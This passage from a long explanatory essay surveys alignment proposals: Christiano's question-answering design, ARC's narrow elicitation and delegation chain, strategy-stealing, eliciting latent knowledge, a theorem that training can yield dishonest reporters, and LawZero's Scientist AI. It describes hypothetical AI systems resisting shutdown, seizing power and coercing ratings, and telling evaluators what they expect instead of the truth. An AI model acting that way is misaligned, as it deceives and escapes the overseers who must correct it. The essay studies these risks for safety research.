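For example, if one action leads to an outcome valued at 0.65 and the other to one valued at 0.60, the user picks the better action with probability 0.525 and the worse one with probability 0.475. This randomness makes the probability of a right answer reflect how much the decision matters. If the user always picked the better action, a trivial decision would count as much as a disastrous one.

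The theorem compares this system, A, with any other AI, B. If B would achieve a higher expected considered utility than A, then running B produces a distribution of questions on which B is right more often than A.

The proof replaces A's decisions with B's one at a time. Suppose there are *n* decisions, and let *V*ₖ be the considered utility when B makes the first *k* of them and A makes the rest. *V*₀ is then A's own result and *V*ₙ is B's. The only difference between *V*ₖ₋₁ and *V*ₖ is who makes decision *k*, since B makes all the earlier decisions in both cases and A makes all the later ones. By the user's rule for choosing, *V*ₖ − *V*ₖ₋₁ is therefore the probability that B answers question *k* correctly minus the probability that A does. Adding up these differences gives

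(*V*₁ − *V*₀) + (*V*₂ − *V*₁) + … + (*V*ₙ − *V*ₙ₋₁) = *V*ₙ − *V*₀,

because all the terms in between cancel. If B does better overall, the sum is positive. So if someone runs B and picks one of its questions at random, B is more likely than A to answer it correctly, by an average of (*V*ₙ − *V*₀)/*n*.

Suppose setting up the vaccine plant requires three decisions: where to build, how to cool the machinery and where to send the waste. The numbers in this table are invented.

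| Site | Cooling | Waste | Considered utility | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decides | A decides | A decides | 0.60 | – |
| B decides | A decides | A decides | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| B decides | B decides | A decides | 0.65 | 0 |
| B decides | B decides | B decides | 0.72 | +0.07 |

The changes add up to 0.12, which is B's overall advantage, so over three questions B is more likely to be right by an average of four percentage points. On cooling, the two systems either agree or make equally good choices. B doesn't have to be better at every step. If the utilities had gone from 0.60 to 0.70, down to 0.55 and then up to 0.72, the changes would still add up to 0.12.

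Now let B be the reference human, making every decision by hand. If people could expect the human to get a better result than A, they would also have a set of questions that they expected the human to answer better than the box. Christiano assumed that no such set exists, so the system should do at least as well as the human would, according to the user's considered judgement. More generally, if the deliberation captures what the user values, the only way to improve the outcome is to build a better question-answerer.

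The theorem still holds when a system makes many decisions, but its assumption about the box then has to hold almost perfectly. Considered utility can't rise by more than 1 in total, so over a million decisions B's average advantage can't exceed one in a million. A box that is worse than a human by that margin could still turn the best possible future into the worst. The whole difference might also come from one decisive question. Ordinary tests of the box's accuracy would therefore have little chance of detecting a fatal shortfall.

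### The 2012 version made the same judgement a goal

The imagined deliberation comes from earlier work, where it defined the AI's goal. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (April 2012), Christiano tried to state idealised values precisely enough for an AI to pursue them. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of finding out what is valuable instead of a list of valuable things. Christiano didn't consider his version an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

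The goal combines a mathematical description of one person's brain, *H*, with an idealised computer, *T*, with unlimited computing power. The definition of *H* relies on a brute-force search for a model that fits brain scans. The imagined person uses the computer for as long as they like and then outputs a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a short summary of the proposal, Christiano says that people under threat of catastrophe should concentrate on survival and leave the philosophy to someone "on a more relaxed schedule". He adds that nobody should run an AI with this goal, but that its precision makes it easier to say what is wrong with it.

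Some of the problems readers raised arise because the AI wants the number to be high. At first, the AI may know little about what the number depends on, but it can already see that more computing power would help it find out. One commenter feared that it would consume the universe to do the calculation. Another replied that an AI clever enough to take over the world for this purpose could probably work out that it should do so without destroying anything.

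The imagined person might simulate the AI to see how it would respond to different instructions. The AI could then gain by being the kind of system that leads the person to choose an easily satisfied goal. One suggested remedy is for the person not to simulate the AI, at least until they are powerful enough to do so safely.

If a box that only answers questions really has no aims of its own, it doesn't prefer a high number to a low one, so it has no reason to seize computers or influence the imagined person. This design therefore avoids the dangers that come from the AI's motive, but it still has every danger that comes from the deliberation itself.

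### Nobody can run or test the deliberation

Christiano's main objection to his own question-answering design is that the quality of its decisions depends on a process that nobody can ever carry out. The builders therefore have no results to use in checking whether their definition is reasonable. On Arbital, he divides the problem into the lack of tests, the strangeness of the imagined user's situation and the lack of training data.

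The imagined user would have experiences completely unlike everyday life, and might come to reason very differently from the real user. Christiano's example is a user who becomes convinced that they are in a simulation and starts behaving erratically. A commenter on the 2012 version similarly worried that somebody who was kidnapped and told to spend the rest of their life deciding whether to cure Brad of cancer might become resentful or mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite.

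Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by creating a very pleasant place to work and a community to work with. But he admitted that anyone who found an apparently infinite computer would soon realise they were hypothetical. In their place, he said, he would change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Another commenter suggested that the simulated people might, on reflection, be selfish and tell the AI to favour them over everybody alive.

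The pleasant community is also hard to create. Another commenter pointed out that the first person would have to produce simulated people, organise them into a productive society and keep everyone's values from drifting, including their own. Early choices about the surroundings might change all the later ones. A more mundane danger is that the person starts a program that never finishes, and so never gives an answer. A time limit would prevent that, but it would also rule out the very long calculations that the proposal is meant to allow.

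*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) objects that builders can't define such a person without making ethical choices. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at thinking, so a good model might leave it out. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, seems to be part of what makes people care about each other. Builders must also choose whose brain to use and how long the deliberation should last. If small differences in these choices lead to very different conclusions, the builders will have decided much of the ethics themselves without noticing. The objection applies equally to the question-answering design, whose builders must choose the examples that define the user and the setting in which that user thinks.

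Builders can ask real people what they think after an hour or a week of thought, and reward the box for predicting their answers. They have no such training data for a thousand years of thought, so they have to hope that the box's skill transfers from the short cases to the long ones. Christiano says that this may or may not happen. He also warns that many approaches to AI rely on finding strategies that work well in practice, so people may not end up with a general question-answerer.

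A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* shows how a precise definition can be useless to an AI that has to reason about it. Suppose the definition contains a cryptographic hash of the brain scans instead of the scans themselves. A hash is a short code that identifies the data but nobody can feasibly reverse. With unlimited computing power, the definition still picks out the same person, and people can still guess that this person would condemn torture. An AI with only the definition could not work that out.

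The proposed answer is that the AI could notice how well people predict each other, then copy their methods or ask them. The commenter doubted that the AI could ask anything useful when nobody knows how to define "torture" formally. Today's language models largely avoid this notation problem because they accept questions in ordinary English, but they still have no examples of what anyone concludes after a thousand years of reflection.

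Christiano finds these problems troubling but not fatal. He thinks that a failed system would probably just not work, and that success is more likely than a malignant failure. His view is plausible if the box can't predict the deliberation and answers more or less at random, because a long series of random decisions achieves very little. It is less reassuring if the box correctly predicts a deliberation that goes mad, since the system would then carry out the mad user's instructions competently. Christiano takes the objections as a reason to look for designs that let builders train an AI on the same kind of problem they want it to solve.

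### The motive goes but the prediction stays

If the design worked, it would be a counterexample to the requirement, because the box answers questions, the program follows the answers, and neither intrinsically cares about anybody's idealised values. Builders could also correct a mistake in their definition of the user without having to overcome an AI's attachment to the old definition, as they would if the AI's goal were a wrongly specified CEV.

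But under the simplified third step, the living programmers have no veto unless somebody adds one. The complete system behaves as if it were maximising considered utility, even though no part of it has that goal. When programmers try to switch the program off, it queries the box about whether the user would, after long thought, prefer it to stop or carry on. The imagined user may well say "stop", since they can understand why people want off switches. They could even tell the AI to rewrite its own code. If the definition has gone wrong, however, the answer may be "carry on", and the program will do so, just as an AI that cared about the outcome would.

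Moving idealised values from the AI's goal into the question it answers removes a dangerous motive, but every decision still depends on a judgement that no real person has made. Anyone who doubts that builders can define those values, or that an AI can predict them, therefore has nearly as much reason to distrust this design as to distrust CEV. In their 2021 proposal, Christiano and colleagues also use an AI that answers questions, but they ask it about ordinary matters, such as whether people are alive and safe.

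## The argument that honest answers about ordinary facts are enough

Christiano and colleagues rule out asking an honest AI how good the consequences of each plan would be. To judge a distant future, people would need facts that nobody could explain to them in familiar terms, and concepts they haven't developed yet. For example, if a plan would create an alien form of life, they would have to know whether that life matters morally. An AI could answer only by choosing a meaning for "good" on its own, and no one could check the choice.

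Proponents of the sufficiency argument claim that honest answers about ordinary facts are enough to reach a good long-run future, without anyone asking the AI what is good. People would ask whether the workers at a factory will be alive tomorrow, whether they will have eaten, and whether anyone will have hurt them. If a camera shows the workers looking well, people would also ask whether it does so because they are well.

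### Narrow elicitation

Narrow elicitation means getting honest answers only to questions that people already understand and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what was happening. The AI doesn't have to teach people new concepts or decide borderline cases of old ones. It can even leave out important events if people have no way of asking about them.

Christiano and colleagues compare a good future to a diamond in a vault. Their main example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can't follow what the machinery does, but can still ask whether the diamond is on its pedestal and whether the camera is showing the real room. In the argument that honest answers are enough, people take the place of the diamond. If AIs keep people safe and leave them room to become wiser, people can put off the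 hard questions about what they want until they are better able to answer them.

Borderline cases matter less than they might seem to, because a future that is going well doesn't raise puzzles about whether people are alive, healthy and happy. If a plan would make it unclear whether the figures walking around a town are still people, something has already gone wrong, and the builders can reject the plan without deciding what counts as a person. This rule biases the system against strange futures, including some good ones, since people who freely chose to replace parts of their brains with machinery might also become borderline cases. It is still a reasonable rule for deciding what an AI does in the near term, and people who want such changes can approve them later, one step at a time.

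### Asking why people look well

A camera could show healthy staff when there are none. The data may not come from the camera, or the camera may be pointing at a moving picture. The figures may be machines in human shape, actors pretending to be happy, or the original staff with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In each case, somebody has to work to keep up the appearance. A moving picture could show anything, so it shows the staff eating lunch only because somebody made it show that. So people need to ask why the staff look well, and an honest AI can't give the ordinary explanation when it is false.

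The AI doesn't have to give the true explanation, however. Suppose somebody swaps a chair for an identical one at 7.05. It would be plainly false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, even though philosophers can argue about whether a chair replaced piece by piece is still the same chair. If the swap relied on technology that people can't understand, the AI can say so, and that is enough to make them suspicious of the plan.

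The questions can work even if people's theories are wrong. In another of Christiano and colleagues' examples, people believe that a "miasma", or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party because they infected each other, the AI can reasonably say that miasma was present, since that is people's name for whatever makes guests fall ill together. If a terrorist used the guest list to poison all ten, the AI should not say that miasma was present, because the same pattern of illness has a different cause.

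Asking about causes also avoids some difficult definitions. If an AI assembles a strawberry out of atoms, people may disagree over whether it is a strawberry. They can instead ask whether the fruit grew on a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from another plant's seed, and so on, back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. Similarly, they can check that the people at tomorrow's lunch are the ones who came to work today without defining "human" for every possible arrangement of atoms.

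A known gap in this method is that honest answers may not reveal some kinds of manipulation. Suppose Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris". If a tiny machine in his head supplied the answer, an honest AI couldn't say that he remembered it from school, because that would be false. But if she asks him for a random number and he says "7", people expect no explanation beyond chance. If a machine nudged him towards 7, its influence would be one more fact about neurons that people don't understand, so the AI may call his choice random. Someone could exploit this to change people's values without their noticing, and Christiano and colleagues look for a separate defence against such manipulation.

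### The delegation chain

Answers about lunch can rule out a massacre tomorrow, but a factory may affect the world for centuries. To judge effects that far away, Christiano and colleagues propose a delegation chain, a sequence in which each person picks the future person whose judgement they trust next. If the person at the start is called Maya, it works like this:

1. The AI considers many actions and predicts the world that each would lead to. Most of these worlds contain possible future versions of Maya.
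2. Maya asks what happens to these people over the next 24 hours, and picks the one she would most trust to decide for her. This will usually be a version of herself from tomorrow, but she may pick somebody else if she is about to die or thinks that they would decide more wisely.
3. The person she picked chooses the next one from the same set of predicted worlds, by asking the same kinds of questions. Since this person doesn't exist yet, the AI has to predict the choice.
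4. After many links, the AI predicts how much the last person would like each available action, and takes the one that this person likes best.

Suppose Maya owns a vaccine plant, and her AI is deciding tonight what to do with the profits. It could save them in an account that only she controls, or spend them all at once on a concert hall. A real chain would have many more links and shorter steps between them, but three links are enough to show how it works.

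At the first link, the AI shows Maya a predicted video of tomorrow evening for each action, and she is eating dinner in both. She asks why. The AI answers that if it saves the money, the video will show her eating because there will be food on the table. If it builds the hall, the video will be an old recording, and she will go hungry because there will be no money left for food. She picks the future Maya who eats.

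At the second link, that Maya compares the people she could be in a year. One has been ill for months without seeing a doctor. Another is healthy, sees her friends and has started to study ecology. She picks the student. At the third link, the student compares the people she could be ten years after that. One has spent the decade reading and arguing with other people about what their valley needs. Another has hardly left her house. She picks the first, and that Maya judges tonight's choice between saving and building.

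The last Maya may value things today's Maya has never heard of, and she can judge effects today's Maya couldn't. Yet each Maya in the chain only compared lives close enough to her own for her to understand, and none of them had to say what a good century looks like.

### Waiting without knowing what people will want

The AI can't know what the last Maya will want done with the profits, but it may not need to. The invented scores in this table show how pleased she would be with each action, depending on what she has come to value.

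| What the last Maya wants | Profits saved | Concert hall built |
|---|---|---|
| A restored wetland | 90 | 10 |
| A free clinic | 90 | 10 |
| A concert hall | 90 | 100 |

If the three wishes are equally likely, saving scores 90 on average and building scores 40. Let *p* be the probability that she will want a concert hall. Building is better only if

100*p* + 10(1 − *p*) > 90,

which means that *p* must be greater than 8/9, or about 89 per cent. Unless the AI is that sure of her future tastes, it should keep the money. It needs to know only that money is useful for most purposes, and that she would be unhappy to find it gone.

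An AI that keeps people safe and gathers influence for them to use later could serve their values while knowing almost nothing about those values. Christiano and colleagues don't expect any AI to predict in detail what distant people will think. They hope rough predictions will be good enough for an AI to behave safely and keep up with its competitors.

Waiting scores well in the table because Maya loses little by waiting. If the wetland will dry up for good within five years, saved money can't bring it back, and an AI that keeps her options open would have to protect the wetland now, before anyone knows whether she will care about it. Christiano and colleagues answer that AIs should meanwhile do "the basics", as people's present moral views define them. That works for feeding people and preventing wars, but it offers less guidance when people disagree about what the basics include, or when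 protecting one option means giving up another.

### Complications in the chain

Christiano and colleagues offer this as a rough proposal to illustrate how narrow answers might be enough, and don't claim that it is precise or even desirable. In a real case, nobody can be sure which world an action will lead to, so Maya would have to choose between probability distributions over future people. One of those people, chosen at random, would then evaluate the next distribution, which raises the question of how to combine different people's judgements. Christiano and colleagues think this problem has a solution but don't give one.

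Another complication is that someone further along the chain may be in a bad position. She may have no food for the night, for example, and by then the AI may be unable to help. She would prefer that it had acted differently the week before. The AI ought to take that preference into account now, but under the simple procedure she only chooses the next person.

The AI also has to answer conditional questions, such as what Maya would say next week if it took one action today and a different one on Friday. It is unclear whether it could, but Christiano and colleagues think it plausible because any agent that plans far ahead has to consider such possibilities at least implicitly. People wouldn't have to think of every question themselves. Two AIs could debate which future person Maya should trust, and back up their claims with honest answers about what happens to each candidate.

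Unlike the imagined person in Christiano's 2012 proposal, the people in the chain live fairly normal lives, in worlds the AI has to predict anyway. Builders can also test the early links, though not the last one. If the AI predicts what Maya will say tomorrow about her dinner, they can wait a day and ask her.

### A goal for the AI or a check on it

People could keep the chain's verdicts outside the AI, as a standard for approving or rejecting what it proposes, and then the AI clearly wouldn't need to care intrinsically about idealised values. Or they could train the AI to pursue whatever the last person in the chain would like. That person's opinion is a kind of idealised value, because it is what somebody would come to want after long growth and learning. If the training worked perfectly, the AI's goal would depend on idealised values, even though it could act for years without knowing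 what they were.

Christiano and colleagues mostly describe the training version. They imagine an AI called Cakey, whose developers reward it for making delicious cakes. It becomes very clever, seizes power and forces everybody to give its cakes top marks for ever. To avoid this, they hope to extract the knowledge Cakey would have gained, without training any AI to maximise cake scores. They would translate that knowledge into human concepts, such as "people" and "alive". People with AI assistants would then score predicted futures by whether everyone is safe and still has options, and a new AI would be trained on those scores.

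They think the translation is much of the difficulty of the whole plan. But they also say the last step could fail even if everything before it went perfectly, because the new AI might behave well during training and seek power afterwards. Honest answers would give the developers a good training target, but wouldn't guarantee that the AI they trained would pursue it.

ARC has also described a simpler use of honest answers that is closer to a veto. Overseers learn what an action would lead to and then say whether they like it. This doesn't need a chain of imaginary people for everyday decisions, but the overseers have to judge long-term plans themselves, which is the difficulty the chain was meant to solve.

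### Assumptions and conditions

Christiano and colleagues state four assumptions behind the proposal:

- Keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People accept a future in which AIs mostly wait for them to work out what is good and provide the basics in the meantime, and this doesn't stop the AIs from gathering resources.
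- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say, at least as complicated as the reasoning in the argument itself.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can follow reasoning of that kind too.

If these hold, Christiano and colleagues expect good results from an AI that is as capable as any unaligned AI, is at least minimally competent at reasoning about people, and answers honestly about the futures it predicts.

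Competence about people is probably the easiest standard to reach, since today's language models already discuss everyday human wants quite well. Honesty is much harder, and the rest of the proposal depends on it. If a dishonest AI said Maya was well fed when she was hungry, every later step would start from a false description of her.

The assumption that people are reasonable mainly affects whether the chain ends somewhere good. Christiano and colleagues admit that small errors at each link could add up, but they see this as the same risk people take without AI whenever they make choices that affect who they will become.

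They don't address how complicated or inconsistent human values are, try to define honesty, agency or corrigibility, look for milder forms of optimisation, or settle which theory of rational choice an AI should use. They expect some of these problems to come back, but think a concrete case will make them easier to solve. This is a sensible way to organise research, but it leaves the argument incomplete wherever one of these problems matters. Corrigibility, for example, matters if the AI can ignore the answers people act on.

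### Whether a patient AI can keep up

All of this is of little use if an AI that protects people and waits for their decisions loses to one that doesn't. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might not be able to stay out of this competition. If delegating work to AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, those who refuse have no comparable alternative. He imagined a world with 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of human ability. If things went badly there, the AIs might already control whatever people would need to hand the work to somebody else. His best guess was that one to five years would separate AIs that double human productivity from AIs that make human labour obsolete, so people would have little time to correct a mistake.

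Christiano's reason for thinking a patient AI could compete comes from his essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a comparable strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. If an AI that wants paperclips makes a fortune by trading, Maya's AI can make the same sort of trades and put the money in her account.

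The AI researcher Jessica Taylor gives a simple argument for why this would be valuable. Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. Suppose also that the people divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and able to use them as effectively. By symmetry, each of these 100 equal competitors should expect 1 per cent of the eventual influence. People should therefore expect to keep 99 per cent between them, even though none of them yet knows what they want it for.

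Christiano and colleagues say their first two assumptions about the chain are essentially this one. They add that an unaligned AI has to solve a similar planning problem. It must gather resources for future copies of itself, which will do the same for later copies, much as Maya's AI has to plan for a long series of future Mayas. The safe AI's only extra work is to understand what Maya means by "safe" and how she wants to develop. If no AI can influence the distant future, the safe one loses nothing by concentrating on the near term.

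Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and thinks the most important is a failure of alignment itself. If clever AIs always end up wanting paperclips, building a clever AI is a good strategy only for somebody who wants paperclips. Several of the others apply only to an AI that has people to look after. A rival that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release a plague, and people can't make an equally frightening threat in return. The rival can also try to persuade people to want something else, which would redirect an AI that serves whatever they want. A small minority might also threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half of everything, and a majority that wants the world to survive can't copy that threat.

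Looking after people also takes resources. In one of Christiano's examples, unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of resources and spends all of it on gaining long-term influence, while people spend only a tenth of theirs on this. The ratio of their efforts is then 9.9 to 1 instead of 99 to 1, so the AI might end up with about a tenth of the influence. People would lose some influence by living well in the meantime, but they would keep most of it.

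Christiano treats this mainly as a one-time loss, but a lasting difference in growth would be much worse. Suppose people's side starts with 99 times the resources of its rival and grows by 50 per cent a year, while the rival grows by 60 per cent. The rival catches up after ln 99 ÷ ln(1.6/1.5), or about 71 years, and then pulls ahead. The competition premise depends heavily on whether caution causes a one-time loss or slows growth every year. Feeding people would probably become a smaller burden as wealth grew, but waiting for slow human approval at every step could hold the AI back for as long as the rule lasted.

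Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, doubts that an AI can both respect people's short-term wishes and compete over the long term. People make many mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, including failing to understand the subtle strategies they would need to copy. An AI that defers to those mistakes will do worse than one that understands people's real goals and pursues them with superhuman skill, especially if unaligned AIs are ready to exploit the errors.

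Christiano replied that by "short-term preferences" he means something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", not instructions such as starting a car company. A preference like that leaves the AI free to choose the strategy. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower wishes, such as arranging a meeting for Tuesday. He suspected that the term had a narrow meaning in arguments for safety and a broad one in arguments for competitiveness.

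Christiano then clarified that by a wish to stay in control he means a wish for what people would count as control on reflection, because they may not be able to tell now whether they are in control. This answers Dai's complaint about competitiveness better than it answers his worry about safety. An AI that followed people's reflective idea of control instead of their current instructions might decide that their attempt to switch it off doesn't express what they really want. The clarification also gives reflection a larger role than questions about food and injury would suggest.

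Another reader asked how people would come to hold 99 per cent of resources. If they failed to solve alignment and deployed powerful AIs anyway, most of the resources would probably belong to unaligned systems from the start. Christiano writes that the assumption "isn't really true", but he considers it a good enough approximation to work with while looking for ways it could fail. He also points out that a large majority doesn't have to copy a dangerous minority, because the majority can stop it.

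The premise is plausible if people already have honest AIs as capable as any others, control most of the resources, and can act together against a rival. It is weak if an unaligned AI gets a long lead, because a late starter can copy its strategy and still remain behind. Replacing the safe AI's goal with humanity's idealised values would solve only part of this problem. The AI wouldn't have to wait for people's approval, but if it cared about keeping them alive, a rival could still pressure it by threatening them.

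### ARC's confidence then and now

Christiano and colleagues wrote, without giving a number, that there was "a good chance" that narrow elicitation would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They also thought that researchers should start with the narrow problem even if they would eventually have to solve a more ambitious one, so their research plan didn't depend on narrow elicitation being enough. Christiano separately estimated that there was about a 50 per cent chance that a solution to eliciting latent knowledge exists even in the worst case, and a 25 per cent chance of progress within a year that would change the overall outlook. These estimates are about whether anyone can get honest answers, so a person could accept them and still doubt that honest answers would be enough.

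*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the proposal, described the proposal as the clearest guide to the problems ARC was working on and how they fitted into its plan for solving alignment in the worst case. In replies to readers, Christiano kept the same division of labour and said that people should decide when and how AI takes part in their moral thinking, without competition rushing them into it.

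The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to a more basic problem. Its recent blog posts are mostly about mechanistic estimation, or predicting what a neural network will do by analysing its internal workings instead of running it on many examples. ARC set up a public contest to improve such estimates for small networks with random settings. These networks are far simpler than an AI that could run a factory, but ARC hopes eventually to use the same kind of analysis to explain why a trained model gives its answers and to determine whether it would stop telling the truth outside training.

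Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and gave it about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He put the chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before then at 20 to 30 per cent, meaning that people can no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. Avoiding that failure doesn't require an AI to care about humanity's idealised values.

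## Whether a superhuman system can be made to answer honestly

The delegation chain depends on honest answers about plans too complicated for anyone to follow, and people can't check most of these answers in advance. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check its answers. "Latent" means hidden from the people asking.

### Two ways of answering about the vault

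The SmartVault thought experiment, in which an AI runs the machinery that protects a diamond, shows how sensible training could fail. The AI has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. To predict well, it has to keep track of the diamond, the doors and any thieves, but it does so in a form that nobody can read. Its builders therefore add a reporter, a component that uses the AI's internal state to answer questions in English. They train the reporter on many nights when they know what happened, asking whether the diamond is still there and rewarding each correct answer.

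They hope to get a direct translator, which would report the AI's own record of the diamond, but they may get a human simulator, which would report what a person watching the video would conclude.

| What happens that night | Is the diamond there? | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it out in full view | No | No | No | No |
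| A thief takes it and puts a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Both reporters get full marks on the quiet night and the open theft, so the rewards don't favour either. They give different answers only on the night when the owner most needs the truth. The human simulator need not be trying to deceive anyone, since it has only learned a rule that earned full marks.

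The builders could stage some thefts with screens, supply the right answers, and install sensors that expose the trick. Training would then penalise a reporter that imitates an inspector with one camera, but not one that imitates an inspector with all the new sensors, and a superhuman AI may know of a theft that fools those sensors too. The builders also cannot assume that training will produce the direct translator because it is simpler. Christiano and colleagues point out that a model of how people reason stays the same size however clever the AI becomes, while a translator has to grow with the AI's picture of the world.

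### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams to describe training. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and separate kinds of node represent facts about the world, an AI's decisions, and the score that training is meant to raise.

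In a diagram of the vault, *Y* could stand for whether the diamond is there, *C* for what the camera shows, *D* for the AI's answer, *E* for the inspector's verdict and *U* for the score. An arrow runs from *Y* to *C* because the diamond affects the picture. Arrows run from *C* to *D* and *E* because the AI and the inspector both see the video. Arrows also run from *D* and *E* to *U*, which is 1 if the answer matches the verdict and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody can base a score on a fact they haven't observed, so no arrow runs directly from *Y* to *U*, and the diamond affects the score only through the video.

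An AI also has its own model of the world, which may differ from the true one. Friedl and colleagues call an answer *y* honest if the AI, given everything it observes (*o*), thinks no other answer more probable:

Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every possible answer *ŷ*,

where the probabilities come from the AI's own model. An AI that is 60 per cent sure the diamond has gone therefore answers honestly if it says that the diamond has gone.

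Honest answers can still be false if the AI has too little information or a poor model of the world. Friedl and colleagues illustrate a poor model with a football referee who has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes they have been bribed, so he honestly overrules a correct report.

Neither problem need affect a very capable AI that can observe enough. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that keeps making near-perfect decisions however its surroundings change must have a nearly correct model of what causes what. Suppose the AI's observations are enough to settle whether the diamond is there. A perfect model would give the true answer a probability of 1, and a nearly perfect one slightly less. As long as that probability is above one half, the true answer is also the AI's best guess, so the honest answer is the true one.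 This seems to help developers, who can't look up what an AI believes but can often reward it for true answers.

In practice, though, developers reward what an evaluator believes is true. Suppose that thefts with screens appear in the training data and always fool the inspector, who marks "the diamond is there" as correct. An AI that has noticed this gets a higher score by agreeing with him. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible in training is dishonest. Random mistakes are less harmful. If the inspector mislabels one night in ten at random, an AI that knows the truth still does best by reporting it, because he marks the true answer correct nine times out of ten.

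The main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make one in some situation outside it. An AI might acquire the goal of giving the true answer, or the goal of giving the answer the evaluator would give. The two answers are identical in every training case, so both goals earn a perfect score. On the night with the screen, however, an AI with the second goal says that the diamond is there, because the evaluator would say so. A training method that does not favour one AI over another when they do equally well in training may produce either, so it cannot guarantee an honest AI even if every label is correct.

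Economists have ways of getting people to reveal private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. As Friedl and colleagues explain, this works because the auctioneer really hands over the object. But ELK requires an AI that keeps telling the truth when no reward depends on it. People can't reward the AI for being right about what happened to the diamond if they will never find out.

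### Ways around the theorem

The theorem applies to training methods that are "indifferent" between equally capable AIs, and Friedl and colleagues count a method as indifferent if, as far as its developers know, it might produce either AI. The conclusion is therefore very close to the assumption, since anyone who accepts that training could produce either a direct translator or a human simulator already accepts that it isn't certain to produce the translator. The theorem is still useful because it shows that even perfect labels don't remove the danger, contrary to what many people would expect. Developers need some further reason to think that training will favour honesty.

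If developers could look inside the AI and see that a reporter drew its answers from a model of the inspector instead of the AI's record of the diamond, they could reject it, however well its answers scored. Such a method depends on more than behaviour, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Friedl and colleagues hope that others will develop such methods, but note that developers usually lack precise, readable access to what an AI believes.

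Honesty might also be likely but not certain. The theorem does not quantify the risk of dishonesty, and would hold even if training produced an honest AI 999 times out of 1,000. One failure in a thousand could be too many if the AI might take over the world, but developers would still be far better off knowing those odds than having no idea.

The theorem is too optimistic in one respect. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that "the diamond is there" means the same to both. A superhuman AI might think in concepts people have no words for, and Friedl and colleagues admit that an honest answer would then be hard even to define. Narrow elicitation reduces this difficulty by limiting questions to familiar things such as diamonds and lunch, but ordinary feedback can't guarantee honest answers even to these easy questions.

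### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, are more hopeful. Many work at LawZero, a research non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. Their design, called Scientist AI, centres on a Predictor that assigns probabilities to statements. They want it to forecast what agents will do and what its own answers will cause, without itself being an agent that picks answers for their effects.

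They use "honest" in a different sense from Friedl and colleagues. For them, an honest answer is calibrated and non-strategic, which means that it depends only on the starting assumptions and the data, and never on what the answer would bring about. Their standard is a Bayesian posterior. It starts from a prior *P*₀, which spreads belief over many possible causal models of the world, and updates on a fixed dataset *D*:

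*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*).

This is the probability of statement *y* in context *x*, given the data. It can be wrong if the data are poor. A perfect Predictor would output exactly this number, whatever else its network might represent.

Before training, software labels direct measurements, the output of programs and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something. From the Flat Earth Society's website, for example, the Predictor learns that the Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, not that this is true.

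If a record states that a guard wrote "the diamond is safe", the system must consider the possible explanation that the diamond really is safe. Another component, the Explainer, proposes further explanations, such as that the guard was looking at a screen, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. Developers can then ask whether the diamond is safe and, separately, whether a guard would say that it is. This is a direct attempt to avoid a human simulator. Bengio and colleagues expect it to work because a single fact about the diamond can explain a guard's note, an alarm log and an insurance claim, whereas a theory about what people say has to explain each one separately.

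The training objective must reach its minimum only when the Predictor matches the posterior on every question. Developers may penalise a forecast for being inaccurate, but never because it led to an outcome somebody disliked. They also can't choose between saved versions of the Predictor by how each performed in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance.

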